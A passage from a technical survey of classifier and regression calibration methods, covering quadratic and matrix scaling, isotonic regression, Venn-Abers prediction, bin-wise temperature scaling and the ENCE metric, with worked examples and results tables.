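Here $s$ is the score and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The term with $a$ dominates when $s$ is near zero, and the term with $b$ dominates when $s$ is near one. With $a = 1$, $b = 0.5$ and $c = 0$, a score of 0.01 stays at about 0.01, while a score of 0.99 falls to 0.91. This would suit a network that is overconfident only about positive predictions.

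With $a = b = 1$ and $c = 0$, the formula leaves every score unchanged. With $a = b$ it becomes Platt scaling on the logits, and with $c = 0$ as well it becomes temperature scaling, as *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) notes. Keeping $a$ and $b$ positive makes the corrected probability rise with the score.

Quadratic scaling adds a squared term to Platt scaling, which also gives three parameters:

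$$q = \sigma(\gamma z^2 + \alpha z + \beta)$$

Berta and colleagues derive it from bell curves with different spreads. If $\sigma_-$ and $\sigma_+$ are the standard deviations of the logits in the negative and positive classes, the squared term has the coefficient

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{2\sigma_-^2} - \frac{1}{2\sigma_+^2}$$

When the spreads are equal, $\gamma$ is zero and a straight line is enough.

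A quadratic curve can change direction, so it can reverse the order of cases. Suppose the classes are equally common and their logits are normally distributed, with a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 1 for the negatives, and a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 for the positives. As the logit decreases, the corrected probability falls to 0.03 at about −4.3 and then rises to 0.33 at −7. This rise is correct for these two distributions, but on real data the program would be extrapolating from very few cases. An analyst should check that the curve rises with the logit over the whole range in use.

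In tests on 104 two-class datasets, temperature, Platt and quadratic scaling performed about equally when the calibration set was small, but quadratic scaling performed best with larger sets.

### Vector and matrix scaling

With $K$ classes, vector scaling gives each logit its own multiplier and intercept. Matrix scaling goes further and computes each new logit from all $K$ old ones:

$$q = \mathrm{softmax}(Wz + b)$$

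$W$ is a $K \times K$ matrix of weights and $b$ is a list of $K$ intercepts. The number of parameters grows quickly:

| Method | Parameters | 10 classes | 100 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vector scaling | $2K$ | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Matrix scaling | $K(K+1)$ | 110 | 10,100 | 1,001,000 |

Matrix and vector scaling can both correct for class base rates and change the predicted class. On CIFAR-100, with 5,000 calibration images, matrix scaling has about two parameters per image. In Guo and colleagues' test, it raised the 110-layer ResNet's ECE from 16.5% to 25.5%. Vector scaling learned nearly the same multiplier for every class, so it was close to temperature scaling. Guo and colleagues concluded that network miscalibration is a simple, low-dimensional problem.

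That conclusion does not hold for every network. On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling lowered the log loss of LeNet, a small, older network, by 0.023, while vector scaling lowered it by 0.076. For the 110-layer ResNet, the reductions were almost identical, at 0.149 with temperature scaling and 0.150 with vector scaling.

### What regularisation does

Regularisation adds a penalty for large parameters to the log loss, so the fit uses a parameter only if it improves the predictions enough. Structured matrix scaling, Berta and colleagues' method, has three steps:

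1. Apply temperature scaling, so that the logits of all networks have a similar scale.
2. Start from a matrix that leaves the rescaled logits unchanged.
3. Fit changes to this matrix and the intercepts, with separate penalties for the diagonal weights, the off-diagonal weights and the intercepts.

If the penalties are strong enough, the changes shrink to zero and only temperature scaling remains. In the simplest version, the penalties on the diagonal weights and intercepts are proportional to $K/n$, where $n$ is the number of calibration cases. The penalty on the off-diagonal weights is proportional to $K(K-1)/n$. With 5,000 calibration images and ten classes, the two factors are 0.002 and 0.018. With 100 classes they are 0.02 and 1.98, so the fit shrinks the off-diagonal weights much more strongly.

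The table shows the change in log loss on test images for three ResNets with 110 or 152 layers. Negative numbers are improvements. The structured version of vector scaling omits the off-diagonal weights.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | −0.149 | −0.602 | −0.047 |
| Vector scaling, no penalty | −0.150 | −0.598 | −0.015 |
| Structured vector scaling | −0.151 | −0.608 | −0.049 |
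| Matrix scaling, no penalty | −0.146 | +35.361 | – |
| Structured matrix scaling | −0.155 | −0.608 | – |

Without a penalty, matrix scaling performs very badly with 100 classes, and with 1,000 classes even vector scaling loses most of the gain from temperature scaling. The penalties prevent this, but for these networks the extra parameters improve little on a single temperature.

The design of the penalty also matters. Dirichlet calibration, an earlier form of matrix scaling that penalizes off-diagonal weights and intercepts, raised the log loss of the CIFAR-100 ResNet by 0.400. Berta and colleagues used one fixed penalty strength because tuning was too slow, although the method's inventors recommend choosing it by cross-validation for each dataset.

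### Temperature scaling in a churn test

*The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (Roy, 2026) compares temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression on models that predict which telephone customers will leave. The dataset has 7,043 customers, 26.5% of whom left. Roy trained five tree ensembles with class weighting or an equivalent method, and fitted the recalibrators on a fifth of the training data, or about 1,130 customers. The table gives the average ECE over 15 random splits, computed with 15 equal-width evaluation bins.

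| Model | Raw scores | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.030 |
| Random forest | 0.036 | 0.038 | 0.049 | 0.035 |
| Balanced random forest | 0.109 | 0.113 | 0.036 | 0.032 |
| Extra trees | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.054 | 0.034 |
| CatBoost | 0.113 | 0.116 | 0.040 | 0.033 |

Temperature scaling made the three worst-calibrated models slightly or clearly worse. Isotonic regression gave the lowest ECE for every model except gradient boosting. With 1,409 customers in each test set, even a perfectly calibrated model would, by a rough calculation, have a measured ECE of about 0.03. Isotonic regression therefore left little error that this test could detect.

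Roy's explanation is that class weighting pushes the scores towards 0 and 1, leaving few in between, and that one temperature cannot correct such a distribution. But one temperature can correct some distributions of this kind. If the logits were all near 3 or −3 and the true log-odds near 2 or −2, a temperature of 1.5 would correct them.

Temperature scaling's lack of an intercept is a better explanation for the balanced random forest and CatBoost. Training as if the classes were equally common should raise the logits by about $\ln(5{,}174/1{,}869) = 1.0$, and a temperature cannot undo that shift. Platt scaling differs from temperature scaling only by adding an intercept, and it removed about two-thirds of the measured error. It helped extra trees much less, so that model probably also needed a change in the shape of the curve.

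Platt scaling worsened the calibration of the two models with the lowest raw ECE. Fitting the line to the scores instead of the logits could cause this. Roy did not repeat the calibration test on other datasets, so the advantage of isotonic regression over Platt scaling may not hold for them.

### Isotonic regression and its algorithm

Isotonic regression assumes only that the true rate never falls as the score rises. Among all functions $m$ that satisfy this condition, it chooses the one with the lowest squared error on the calibration set:

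$$\min_{m\ \text{non-decreasing}} \sum_i \big(y_i - m(s_i)\big)^2$$

The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm finds the exact solution. It sorts the cases by score and starts with each label as its own fitted value. Whenever a value is lower than the one before it, the algorithm replaces both with their average. If the new average is lower than the value before it, the algorithm pools that value too. The table shows the steps for ten cases.

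| Step | Fitted values, from lowest score to highest |
|---|---|
| Start with the labels | 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| Pool cases 3 and 4 | 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| Pool cases 6 and 7 | 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, 1 |
| Add case 5 to that group | 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.67, 0.67, 0.67, 1, 1, 1 |

The result has four steps, each set to the observed frequency among its cases. Isotonic regression is thus a form of histogram binning in which the labels determine the number of bins and their edges. It can use narrow bins where the true rate changes quickly, and it pools many cases where the labels show no clear rise.

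Isotonic regression also prevents the reversals that fixed bins can produce, where a higher score gets a lower recalibrated probability. In the earlier hospital example with ten equal-width bins, 3 of the 4 patients in the eighth bin were ill (0.75), but only 2 of the 3 in the ninth were (0.67). Pooling the two bins gives both a probability of 5/7, or 0.71.

Isotonic regression uses only the order of the scores, so applying a temperature or a prior correction first, or using logits instead of scores, would not change the fitted values. If several calibration cases have the same score, the algorithm first averages their labels and weights the average by the number of cases. For a new case with a score between two steps, common implementations interpolate between the two values.

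### Ties, extreme values and small samples

The ten cases had ten different scores but now have only four different probabilities. As with histogram binning, these ties reduce sharpness and remove part of the ranking.

Values of exactly 0 and 1 are more dangerous. If the calibration case with the highest score is positive, the top step is 1, because no case with a higher score can lower it. If the true rate at the top is 0.9, this happens 90% of the time. Likewise, if the case with the lowest score is negative, the bottom step is 0.

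In 2,184 tests on two-class problems, isotonic regression lowered the Brier score by 0.0025 on average but raised the log loss by 0.091, a result that Berta and colleagues attribute to these extreme values. Silva Filho and colleagues describe the usual remedy of replacing 0 with a small number $\varepsilon$ and 1 with $1-\varepsilon$. The log loss then depends on $\varepsilon$. A positive case with a fitted value of 0 contributes 6.9 if $\varepsilon$ is 0.001 and 13.8 if it is 0.000001.

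Isotonic regression also overfits small calibration sets, which *Distribution Calibration for Regression* (2019) describes as its main problem. If the scores contained no information and the true rate were always 0.5, the fit would still predict 0 or 1 for at least one case unless the lowest-scoring case was positive and the highest-scoring case was negative. The chance of that exception is one in four, so the fit would make these falsely certain predictions three times out of four, however large the calibration set. With more data, they would affect a smaller share of cases.

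Rare positives limit the number of steps, because every step above zero must contain at least one positive case. With $k$ positive cases, the fit has at most $k+1$ steps, and usually far fewer. In the hospital's calibration set of 10,000 patients, none of the 5,000 patients with the lowest scores had the disease. Isotonic regression gives all of them a probability of exactly 0, as the equal-mass bins did.

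### Centred isotonic regression

Oron and Flournoy (2017), in *Centered Isotonic Regression*, developed a version without most of the flat steps. They wanted to estimate how the response to a drug rises with the dose. Their method places each pooled value at its group's average score and connects these points with straight lines.

Suppose the ten cases above have scores of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. The group with a value of 0.5 has an average score of 0.30, and the group with 0.67 has an average of 0.55. A new case with a score of 0.45 gets a probability of 0.60, and one with a score of 0.65 gets 0.83. Ordinary isotonic regression would give 0.67 to both.

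Oron and Flournoy argue that the change reduces bias. When two neighbouring averages are out of order by chance, the true rates still rise from one to the other. Pooling gives both the same value, which removes only part of the error, while a rising line removes more of it.

The method leaves runs of 0 and 1 unchanged, so the log loss can still be infinite and half of the hospital's patients would still get a probability of 0. Oron and Flournoy also expect the estimates to be somewhat too low near 0 and too high near 1. When positives are rare, the method could therefore underestimate the risk for patients with low scores.

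### Venn-Abers prediction

Venn-Abers prediction fits isotonic regression twice for each new case. The first fit adds the case to the calibration set with a label of 0, and the fitted value for that case is $p_0$. The second fit uses a label of 1 instead and gives $p_1$. The two values form an interval, and a wide interval means that a single label could change the result substantially.

Suppose a new case has a score of 0.90, between the two highest of the ten calibration cases. With a label of 0, the algorithm pools it with the two positive cases just below it, so $p_0$ is 0.67. With a label of 1, $p_1$ is 1. To get one probability, the usual formula is

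$$p = \frac{p_1}{1 - p_0 + p_1}$$

which gives 0.75 here, while ordinary isotonic regression gives 1. For a new case with a score below all ten, $p_0$ is 0, $p_1$ is 0.33 and the combined probability is 0.25.

The formula gives the $p$ for which the added log loss is the same whether the case turns out to be positive or negative. If it is positive, predicting $p$ instead of $p_1$ adds $\ln(p_1/p)$ to the loss. If it is negative, predicting $p$ instead of $p_0$ adds $\ln\frac{1-p_0}{1-p}$.

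The combined probability is never exactly 0 or 1, because $p_1$ is always above 0 and $p_0$ is always below 1. In the hospital example, a new patient with the lowest score would get a probability of about 0.0002. If that patient were ill, their contribution to the log loss would be about 8.5 instead of infinite.

If the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, Venn-Abers prediction also guarantees that the value for the true label is calibrated, whatever the distribution. But the user does not know which value that is, and the guarantee does not extend to the combined probability.

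Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, tested Venn-Abers prediction with 21 types of classifier on two-class datasets. It reduced log loss by 14.2% on average, while isotonic regression increased it slightly. Venn-Abers prediction also had fewer extreme failures than the other methods, but it improved log loss in only 63% of cases, so some large improvements must have raised the average. It increased prediction time by 140% on average.

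Manokhin and Grønhaug took the calibration set from the training data, so they trained the recalibrated classifiers on fewer cases than the uncalibrated ones. Their comparisons therefore include the effect of training on less data. For some of the strongest classifiers, such as CatBoost, the uncalibrated version usually had the lower log loss.

### Few labels and rare positives

The table compares what the methods assume and how they behave when labels or positive cases are scarce. Platt scaling here means the version fitted to the logits.

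| Method | Assumption | Few labels | Rare positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | One factor corrects all logits | Very stable | Cannot correct the base rate |
| Platt scaling | The true log-odds are a straight line in the logit | Stable | Corrects the base rate |
| Beta and quadratic scaling | The true log-odds follow a curve with three parameters | Little gain over Platt scaling | The few positive cases largely determine the extra parameter |
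| Vector scaling | Each class needs its own line | Needs a penalty if there are many classes | Noisy for rare classes |
| Matrix scaling | Each new logit is a weighted sum of all the old ones | Overfits badly without a penalty | Very noisy for rare classes |
| Isotonic regression | The true rate never falls as the score rises | Overfits, often with values of 0 or 1 | Few steps and many zeros |
| Centred isotonic regression | The rate also rises steadily between group centres | Smoother, but can still output 0 or 1 | Many zeros remain |
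| Venn-Abers prediction | As for isotonic regression | Wide intervals and less extreme values | Small probabilities instead of zeros |

When positives are rare, temperature scaling can also raise low probabilities by a large factor, because a temperature above 1 pulls all scores towards 0.5. A temperature of 1.5 lowers a score of 0.953 only to 0.881, but raises a score of 0.001 to 0.0099, nearly ten times as high. If most calibration cases have scores near 0.9, a temperature that suits them could make the probabilities of rare events much too high.

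Platt scaling uses the positive cases more efficiently than bins do. If the hospital's network needed only a new intercept, fitting it to the 100 positive cases would give a standard error of about 0.11, or a relative error of about 11% in every low probability. With four bins, the same 100 cases would give a relative error of about 20% in each bin. Fitting the slope as well makes Platt scaling's error somewhat larger, especially for scores far from those of most positive cases.

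This advantage depends on the true log-odds being roughly linear in the logit. If they bend, isotonic regression can do better than Platt scaling once there are enough positive cases around the bend. An analyst can compare the two by log loss on labelled cases that neither fit used, after clipping the isotonic values away from 0 and 1. With only a few dozen positive cases, this comparison will be noisy, and Platt scaling on the logits is the safer choice.

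## A separate scale factor in each bin

Bin-wise scaling combines temperature scaling with histogram binning by fitting a separate scale factor in each bin. The factor is a temperature for a classifier, while for a regression network, which predicts a quantity such as an energy or a length, it multiplies the predicted error bar.

With one bin, bin-wise scaling is the same as a single global factor. At the other extreme, each calibration case has its own bin. A temperature near zero then gives every correct answer a score of 1, and a very high temperature gives every wrong answer the lowest possible top score. The fit is perfect, but the factors only reflect whether the network was right about those cases, so they are useless for new ones.

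Between these extremes, scaling has an advantage over histogram binning because it keeps different scores in a bin distinct. Suppose a bin of a two-class problem covers scores from 0.80 to 0.95 and has a temperature of 1.5. The corrected probabilities then run from 0.72 to 0.88, whereas histogram binning would give every case in the bin the same value. Wide bins therefore lose little sharpness, and bin-wise scaling should need fewer bins than histogram binning. However, if the temperature makes the average score in a bin equal the observed frequency, that average has the same chance error as a histogram's bin value.

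### Bin-wise temperatures

In a typical test, most images have high scores, so a single temperature suits mainly those images. Ji, Jung and colleagues (2019), in *Bin-wise Temperature Scaling (BTS)*, tested a Wide ResNet, a broader version of the ResNet, on CIFAR-100. Its top scores were too high when they were above 0.4 and too low when they were below it. A single temperature lowered all the top scores, which made those below 0.4 even less accurate.

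Their method sorts the calibration images into bins by top score, then chooses the temperature that minimizes log loss in each bin. They tried equal-width and equal-mass bins. In the equal-mass version, all images with scores above 0.999 share a single bin, because otherwise many bins would separate images whose scores differ by less than 0.0001.

In their main test, Ji and colleagues used 50 bins on 12 combinations of network and dataset. Equal-width bins gave a lower ECE than a single temperature in 10 of the combinations, and equal-mass bins did so in 11. The table shows the ECE on CIFAR-100, in per cent, for different numbers of bins.

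| Network | Raw scores | One temperature | 5 bins | 10 bins | 20 bins | 50 bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 14.13 | 5.20 | 4.92 | 4.90 | 4.90 | 4.98 |
| ResNet-110 | 15.79 | 2.54 | 2.37 | 2.26 | 2.24 | 2.28 |
| DenseNet-100 | 10.29 | 3.55 | 2.28 | 2.32 | 2.15 | 2.37 |
| Wide ResNet | 7.16 | 5.01 | 3.42 | 2.69 | 2.96 | 2.97 |

Five bins did nearly as well as 50 for every network except the Wide ResNet, which needed ten. This fits the expectation that a few wide bins are enough.

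Few of the images have low scores, so Ji and colleagues also tried adding altered copies of the calibration images in the eight bins below 0.8. In the main version, each copy was the original shifted sideways by a few pixels. With these copies and equal-mass bins, the method beat a single temperature in all 12 combinations, and the Wide ResNet's ECE fell from 2.97% to 1.74%.

The copies probably helped by raising the fitted temperatures rather than by making them less noisy. Without them, VGG16 had an ECE of about 5% with both 5 and 50 bins, even though each of the 5 bins held 1,000 calibration images on average. With the copies, its ECE was about 2.5%. The network is probably less accurate on shifted pictures, which would raise the fitted temperatures and happen to offset an error in the original fit. Ji and colleagues warn that strong alterations could make the calibration images too different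 from the test images.

### Matching the average score to the accuracy

In *Network Calibration by Temperature Scaling based on the Predicted Confidence* (2022), Frenkel and Goldberger changed how each bin's temperature is chosen. They use equal-mass bins and look for the temperature at which a bin's average top score equals its accuracy. The average falls steadily as the temperature rises, so a binary search finds this temperature quickly. If a bin's accuracy is below $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes, no temperature works, because the top score is always at least $1/K$.

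The two fits differ because log loss depends on the score of the true class, even when the network's top choice is wrong. Ji and colleagues' temperature therefore also reflects how the network spreads probability over the other classes. Frenkel and Goldberger ignore those classes and target the top-label error directly, which they also use to judge the result.

Frenkel and Goldberger repeat the fit several times, because temperature scaling can change the order of the images by top score and so move some into different bins. The next round fits new temperatures to the new bins. Any new image later goes through the same rounds. They choose the numbers of rounds and bins that give the lowest calibration error on the calibration set. This could favour too many bins, because the same labels also determine the temperatures.

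In Frenkel and Goldberger's first test, with nine combinations of network and dataset and four training losses, their method had a lower ECE than a single temperature in all 36 cases. In a second test, they compared it with Ji and colleagues' method on 13 networks. Ji and colleagues' temperatures gave a lower ECE than a single temperature for six networks, a higher one for six and the same for one. Frenkel and Goldberger's gave a lower ECE for ten of the 13.

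The gains were clearest on ImageNet. For a 152-layer ResNet, the ECE was 2.17% with one temperature, 1.17% with Ji and colleagues' method and 0.94% with Frenkel and Goldberger's. On CIFAR-100, every ECE for the two bin-wise methods was between 1.2 and 2.0%. By a rough calculation, even a perfectly calibrated network would have a measured ECE of 1 to 1.5% on CIFAR-100's test set, so results on that test set can hardly distinguish the two methods.

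Separate temperatures can also reverse the order of cases at a bin edge. Suppose the temperature in a two-class problem is 1.2 for scores just below 0.80 and 1.6 for scores just above. A score of 0.79 becomes 0.75, while a score of 0.81 becomes 0.71.

### A weight instead of a temperature

Frenkel and Goldberger (2022), in *Calibration of Medical Imaging Classification Systems with Weight Scaling*, replace the temperature with a weight $\alpha$ that mixes the scores with equal probabilities for all classes:

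$$q_k = \alpha s_k + \frac{1-\alpha}{K}$$

The weight that makes the average top score $C$ in a bin equal the accuracy $A$ then has a simple formula, so no search is necessary:

$$\alpha = \frac{A - 1/K}{C - 1/K}$$

With seven classes, an average score of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.80, the weight $\alpha$ is 0.87. The program keeps $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, so it can lower the top scores but not raise them, and it leaves underconfident bins unchanged.

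The mixing is risky when some classes are rare. In the example, every class gets a probability of at least 0.019, so a rare disease with a score of 0.0001 would appear almost 200 times as likely as before.

Frenkel and Goldberger tested nine combinations of network and medical dataset. Separate weights for each bin gave the lowest ECE in eight of them, while separate temperatures did better than a single temperature in only six. The weights did not give the lowest ECE for a ResNet-50 on a small set of chest X-rays, with 112 images for calibration and 112 for testing. Its ECE was 2.8% with a single temperature, 4.0% with separate temperatures and 3.8% with separate weights.

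A shortage of calibration images could explain this, but 112 test images are too few to tell. Even a perfectly calibrated network would probably have a measured ECE of several per cent on so few images. On the 1,001 test images of skin lesions in the same study, such a network's measured ECE would be about 2%, close to the best results on that dataset.

### A temperature that changes gradually

A smooth function avoids jumps at the bin edges. In the method that Chakraborty and colleagues tested on long-tailed data, the temperature depends on $q$, the share of calibration images with a top score no higher than the new image's:

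$$T = a(1-q) + b$$

The fit has only two parameters, $a$ and $b$. Chakraborty and colleagues compared this straight line with lines that can bend between 2, 4 or 10 segments of the ranking, using a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100. On ordinary test images, the ECE stayed between 2.24 and 2.26% regardless of the number of segments. Replacing the straight line with ten segments raised the ECE from 8.4 to 8.8% after long-tailed training and from 9.9 to 10.6% on corrupted images.

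However, Chakraborty and colleagues require $a$ and $b$ to be positive, so the lowest scores always get the highest temperature. Other networks need higher temperatures at higher scores. For the ResNet-152 on ImageNet, Frenkel and Goldberger found that the best temperature rose with the score, and the Wide ResNet that Ji and colleagues studied was overconfident only at higher scores. For such networks, the restricted line can do little better than a single temperature, while separate bins allow the temperature to rise with the score.

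### Error bars and z-scores

A regression network can predict a standard deviation $u$ along with each value. For example, it might predict an energy of 5.00 with an error bar of 0.10. The z-score is the error divided by this error bar:

$$Z = \frac{E}{u}$$

where $E$ is the true value minus the predicted one. If the true energy is 5.15, the error is 0.15 and the z-score is 1.5. When the error bars are calibrated, the mean squared z-score is 1. A larger mean indicates that the error bars are too narrow, and a smaller one that they are too wide.

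The simplest correction multiplies every error bar by the same number. Laves, Ihler and colleagues (2020) did this in *Well-Calibrated Regression Uncertainty in Medical Imaging with Deep Learning* for networks that estimate their uncertainty by Monte Carlo dropout, which repeats each prediction with random parts of the network switched off. Before the correction, the error bars were systematically too narrow.

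A single multiplier fails if the small error bars are too narrow and the large ones too wide. Frenkel and Goldberger therefore let the multiplier depend on the predicted variance in *Calibration of A Regression Network Based on the Predictive Variance* (2023). This is bin-wise variance scaling. The program sorts the calibration cases by $u$, divides them into equal-mass bins and computes the mean squared z-score $v$ in each bin. It then multiplies the error bars in that bin by

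$$s = \sqrt{v}$$

Suppose every case in a bin has an error bar of 0.10, but the root-mean-square error is 0.15. The mean squared z-score is $(0.15/0.10)^2 = 2.25$, so the multiplier is 1.5 and the new error bar is 0.15. The predicted values do not change.

This multiplier also minimises the log loss if the errors follow a bell curve. Apart from a constant, the average log loss in the bin is $\ln s + v/(2s^2)$, which is lowest when $s^2 = v$. Pernot (2023), in *Can bin-wise scaling improve consistency and adaptivity of prediction uncertainty*, prints the multiplier as $v^{-1/2}$, which must be a misprint. In the example, $v^{-1/2}$ would shrink the error bar to 0.067 and raise the mean squared z-score to about 5. Pernot's results match $v^{1/2}$, because average calibration on the fitting data is exact after scaling.

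For normally distributed errors, the standard error of the multiplier is about $1/\sqrt{2m}$ of its value, where $m$ is the number of cases in the bin. That is 4.5% with 250 cases and 14% with 25. With one case per bin, the new error bar equals the size of that case's error. Such error bars fit the calibration set perfectly, but nobody can compute them for a new case, because its error is unknown.

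### Calibration across uncertainties and across inputs

Error bars can be right for each level of predicted uncertainty and still be wrong for particular kinds of input. Suppose a network gives an error bar of 0.10 to every molecule, half of them light and half heavy. The root-mean-square error is 0.05 for the light molecules and 0.132 for the heavy ones, so it is 0.10 overall. The error bars are twice as wide as they should be for light molecules and too narrow for heavy ones, but a user who looks only at the error bar can't see this.

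Pernot uses "consistency" for calibration across predicted uncertainties and "adaptivity" for calibration across input features. Binning by predicted uncertainty cannot correct the miscalibration in the example, because all the molecules fall in one bin and get the same scale factor. Binning by mass could correct it, but might leave miscalibration across other features or across the predicted uncertainties.

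### The molecular energy test

Pernot tested bin-wise variance scaling on networks that predict the energy needed to split a molecule into atoms, using small organic molecules from the QM9 dataset. Jonas Busk and colleagues had trained the networks and recalibrated their error bars with isotonic regression, and Busk supplied the original error bars for the comparison. Pernot fitted the multipliers on 10,000 molecules, tested them on another 13,885 and varied the number of bins from 2 to 99.

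The original error bars were too wide, with a mean squared z-score of 0.31 on the fitting data. A single multiplier of 0.56 would correct the average but not the differences between bins, because the mean squared z-score rose with the predicted uncertainty.

For each result, Pernot divided the test molecules into evaluation bins and averaged the absolute value of $\ln\langle Z^2\rangle$ over the bins, where $\langle Z^2\rangle$ is a bin's mean squared z-score. Because of the logarithm, a mean of 2 and a mean of 0.5 count as equally bad. A score of 0.19 means that the error bars in a typical bin are off by about 10%. The "whole set" column uses all the test molecules as one bin. Hetero-atoms are atoms other than carbon and hydrogen.

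| Error bars | Whole set | By predicted uncertainty | By molecular mass | By share of hetero-atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.13 | 1.39 | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| 20 bins by uncertainty | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 40 bins by uncertainty | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| 80 bins by uncertainty | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| 80 bins by mass | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
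| 400 bins by both | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Simulated calibrated errors | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The consistency scores were best with 20 to 40 bins. Both the score by predicted uncertainty and ENCE (explained below) were lowest near 40 bins and slightly worse with more. It took 50 to 80 bins to match isotonic regression on mass and hetero-atoms. When the bins were formed by uncertainty, the log loss was lowest at about 40 bins, but still slightly higher than with isotonic regression.

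These differences are small, and Pernot describes most of the curves as noisy. The test gives no strong reason to prefer bin-wise variance scaling to isotonic regression, but it suggests that the 15 bins Frenkel and Goldberger used are too few for a calibration set of this size.

Binning by mass worked much better on the fitting data than on new molecules. With 80 bins, the score by mass was 0.14 on the fitting data and 0.40 on the test data. Many molecules have identical masses, so it is hard to place bin edges sensibly. Pernot also tried 23 groups based on the number of oxygen and nitrogen atoms. This gave a slightly better score than isotonic regression for hetero-atoms (0.26 against 0.27) but worse scores for everything else. Pernot concludes that simple recalibration after training is unlikely to achieve both consistency and adaptivity.

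The simulated scores in the last row may be too strict a target, because Pernot drew those errors from a normal distribution and the real errors include more extreme values. A later fit by Pernot suggests that z-scores after isotonic regression roughly follow a t distribution with about four degrees of freedom, which has much heavier tails than a normal distribution. By a rough calculation, perfectly calibrated error bars with such errors would score between 0.15 and 0.20 by chance. Isotonic regression and the 40-bin version may therefore already be close to consistent. Their scores by mass, at about 0.3, still indicate a real problem with adaptivity.

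### Why average calibration can worsen

On the fitting data, the mean squared z-score is exactly 1 in every bin after scaling, so it is also 1 overall. Neither holds for new data, because each multiplier has some chance error, and a multiplier that is too small raises the mean squared z-score more than one that is too large by the same amount lowers it.

Suppose two equally full bins need no correction, but their fitted multipliers are 0.8 and 1.2 by chance. On new data, the mean squared z-score is $1/0.8^2 = 1.56$ in the first bin and $1/1.2^2 = 0.69$ in the second. The average is 1.13, so the error bars are too narrow overall, even though both multipliers are off by the same amount.

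If each bin has $m$ cases and the errors are normally distributed, the expected mean squared z-score on new data is $m/(m-2)$. This is 1.008 with 250 cases and 1.09 with 25. Pernot's 400 bins held 25 molecules each, and the mean squared z-score differed from 1 by about 19%. That is roughly twice the 9% that the formula implies, which is plausible for errors with heavier tails.

The formula does not explain all of Pernot's results. When cases were binned by uncertainty alone, average calibration was worst at around 40 bins and better with fewer than 6 or more than 70. Differences between the fitting and test molecules may have caused this pattern. An analyst can check average calibration by computing the overall mean squared z-score on labelled cases that the fit did not use.

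### Why ENCE grows with the number of bins

The expected normalised calibration error (ENCE) is the regression counterpart of ECE. The analyst sorts the test cases by predicted uncertainty into $N$ equal-mass evaluation bins and compares two numbers in each. $\mathrm{RMV}_i$ is the root of the mean predicted variance in bin $i$, and $\mathrm{RMSE}_i$ is the root-mean-square error:

$$\mathrm{ENCE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{|\mathrm{RMV}_i - \mathrm{RMSE}_i|}{\mathrm{RMV}_i}$$

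A bin with error bars of 0.10 and a root-mean-square error of 0.15 contributes 0.5 to the sum.

Like ECE, ENCE averages absolute gaps, so chance errors add up instead of cancelling. Pernot (2023), in *Properties of the ENCE and other MAD-based calibration metrics*, shows that ENCE is proportional to $\sqrt{N}$ when the error bars are calibrated. With $M$ test cases, each bin holds $M/N$ of them. For errors that follow a bell curve, the root-mean-square error in a bin then has a relative standard error of $\sqrt{N/(2M)}$. The average size of a bell-curve error is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times its standard deviation, which gives

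$$\mathrm{ENCE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{N}{\pi M}}$$

For 5,000 perfectly calibrated cases, this is 2.4% with 9 bins, 4.8% with 36 and 8% with 100. Pernot's simulation also gives about 5% for 36 bins.

The number of bins matters much less when the error bars are clearly wrong. If all the error bars are 25% too wide, every bin has a gap of about 0.2, and ENCE stays near 20% until the bins become very small. ENCE therefore detects a large error reliably with 10 or 15 bins, but an ENCE of 5% could be real error or chance.

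Pernot's correction uses several values of $N$. The analyst computes ENCE for each, plots the results against $\sqrt{N}$ and fits a straight line. The intercept, where the line reaches $\sqrt{N} = 0$, estimates the calibration error without the noise. If its confidence interval includes zero, there is no clear evidence of miscalibration. The fit should leave out bins with fewer than about 30 cases, and very small values of $N$ if the points there do not follow the line.

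For the QM9 error bars after isotonic regression, Busk and colleagues reported an ENCE of about 5% with 15 bins. Pernot's intercept was 1.9%, with a small enough uncertainty to exclude zero. The slope was 0.0064, while the formula above gives 0.0048 for 13,885 cases. Heavy tails would make the slope steeper, so the analyst has to estimate it from the data rather than from the formula.

An ordinary regression confidence interval assumes that the points on the line are independent, but these points all come from the same test cases. Resampling the test cases and repeating the whole calculation would give a more reliable interval.

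### Tied error bars after isotonic regression

In regression, isotonic recalibration fits the squared errors as a function of the predicted variance. The fitted function has flat steps, so many cases get the same error bar. In the recalibrated QM9 data, the 13,885 test molecules had only 138 different error bars, 87 of which each applied to just one molecule. About 1,500 molecules shared the most common error bar.

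Equal-mass evaluation bins have to split these groups, and the order of the molecules in the file can determine which members of a group go into which bin. In *Stratification of uncertainties recalibrated by isotonic regression*, Pernot (2023) sorted the molecules with equal error bars by the size of their errors, leaving the predictions unchanged. Compared with the original order, ENCE rose from 0.063 to 0.33 with 50 bins and from 0.05 to 0.13 with 15 bins.

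That ordering is a worst case. Over 250 random orders, ENCE with 50 bins averaged 0.064 and typically varied by only 0.004. Even so, the order could change the result of the intercept test, which rejected perfect calibration in the original order but not in about 8% of the random orders. With a similar measure based on the variance of the z-scores, 34% of the random orders passed.

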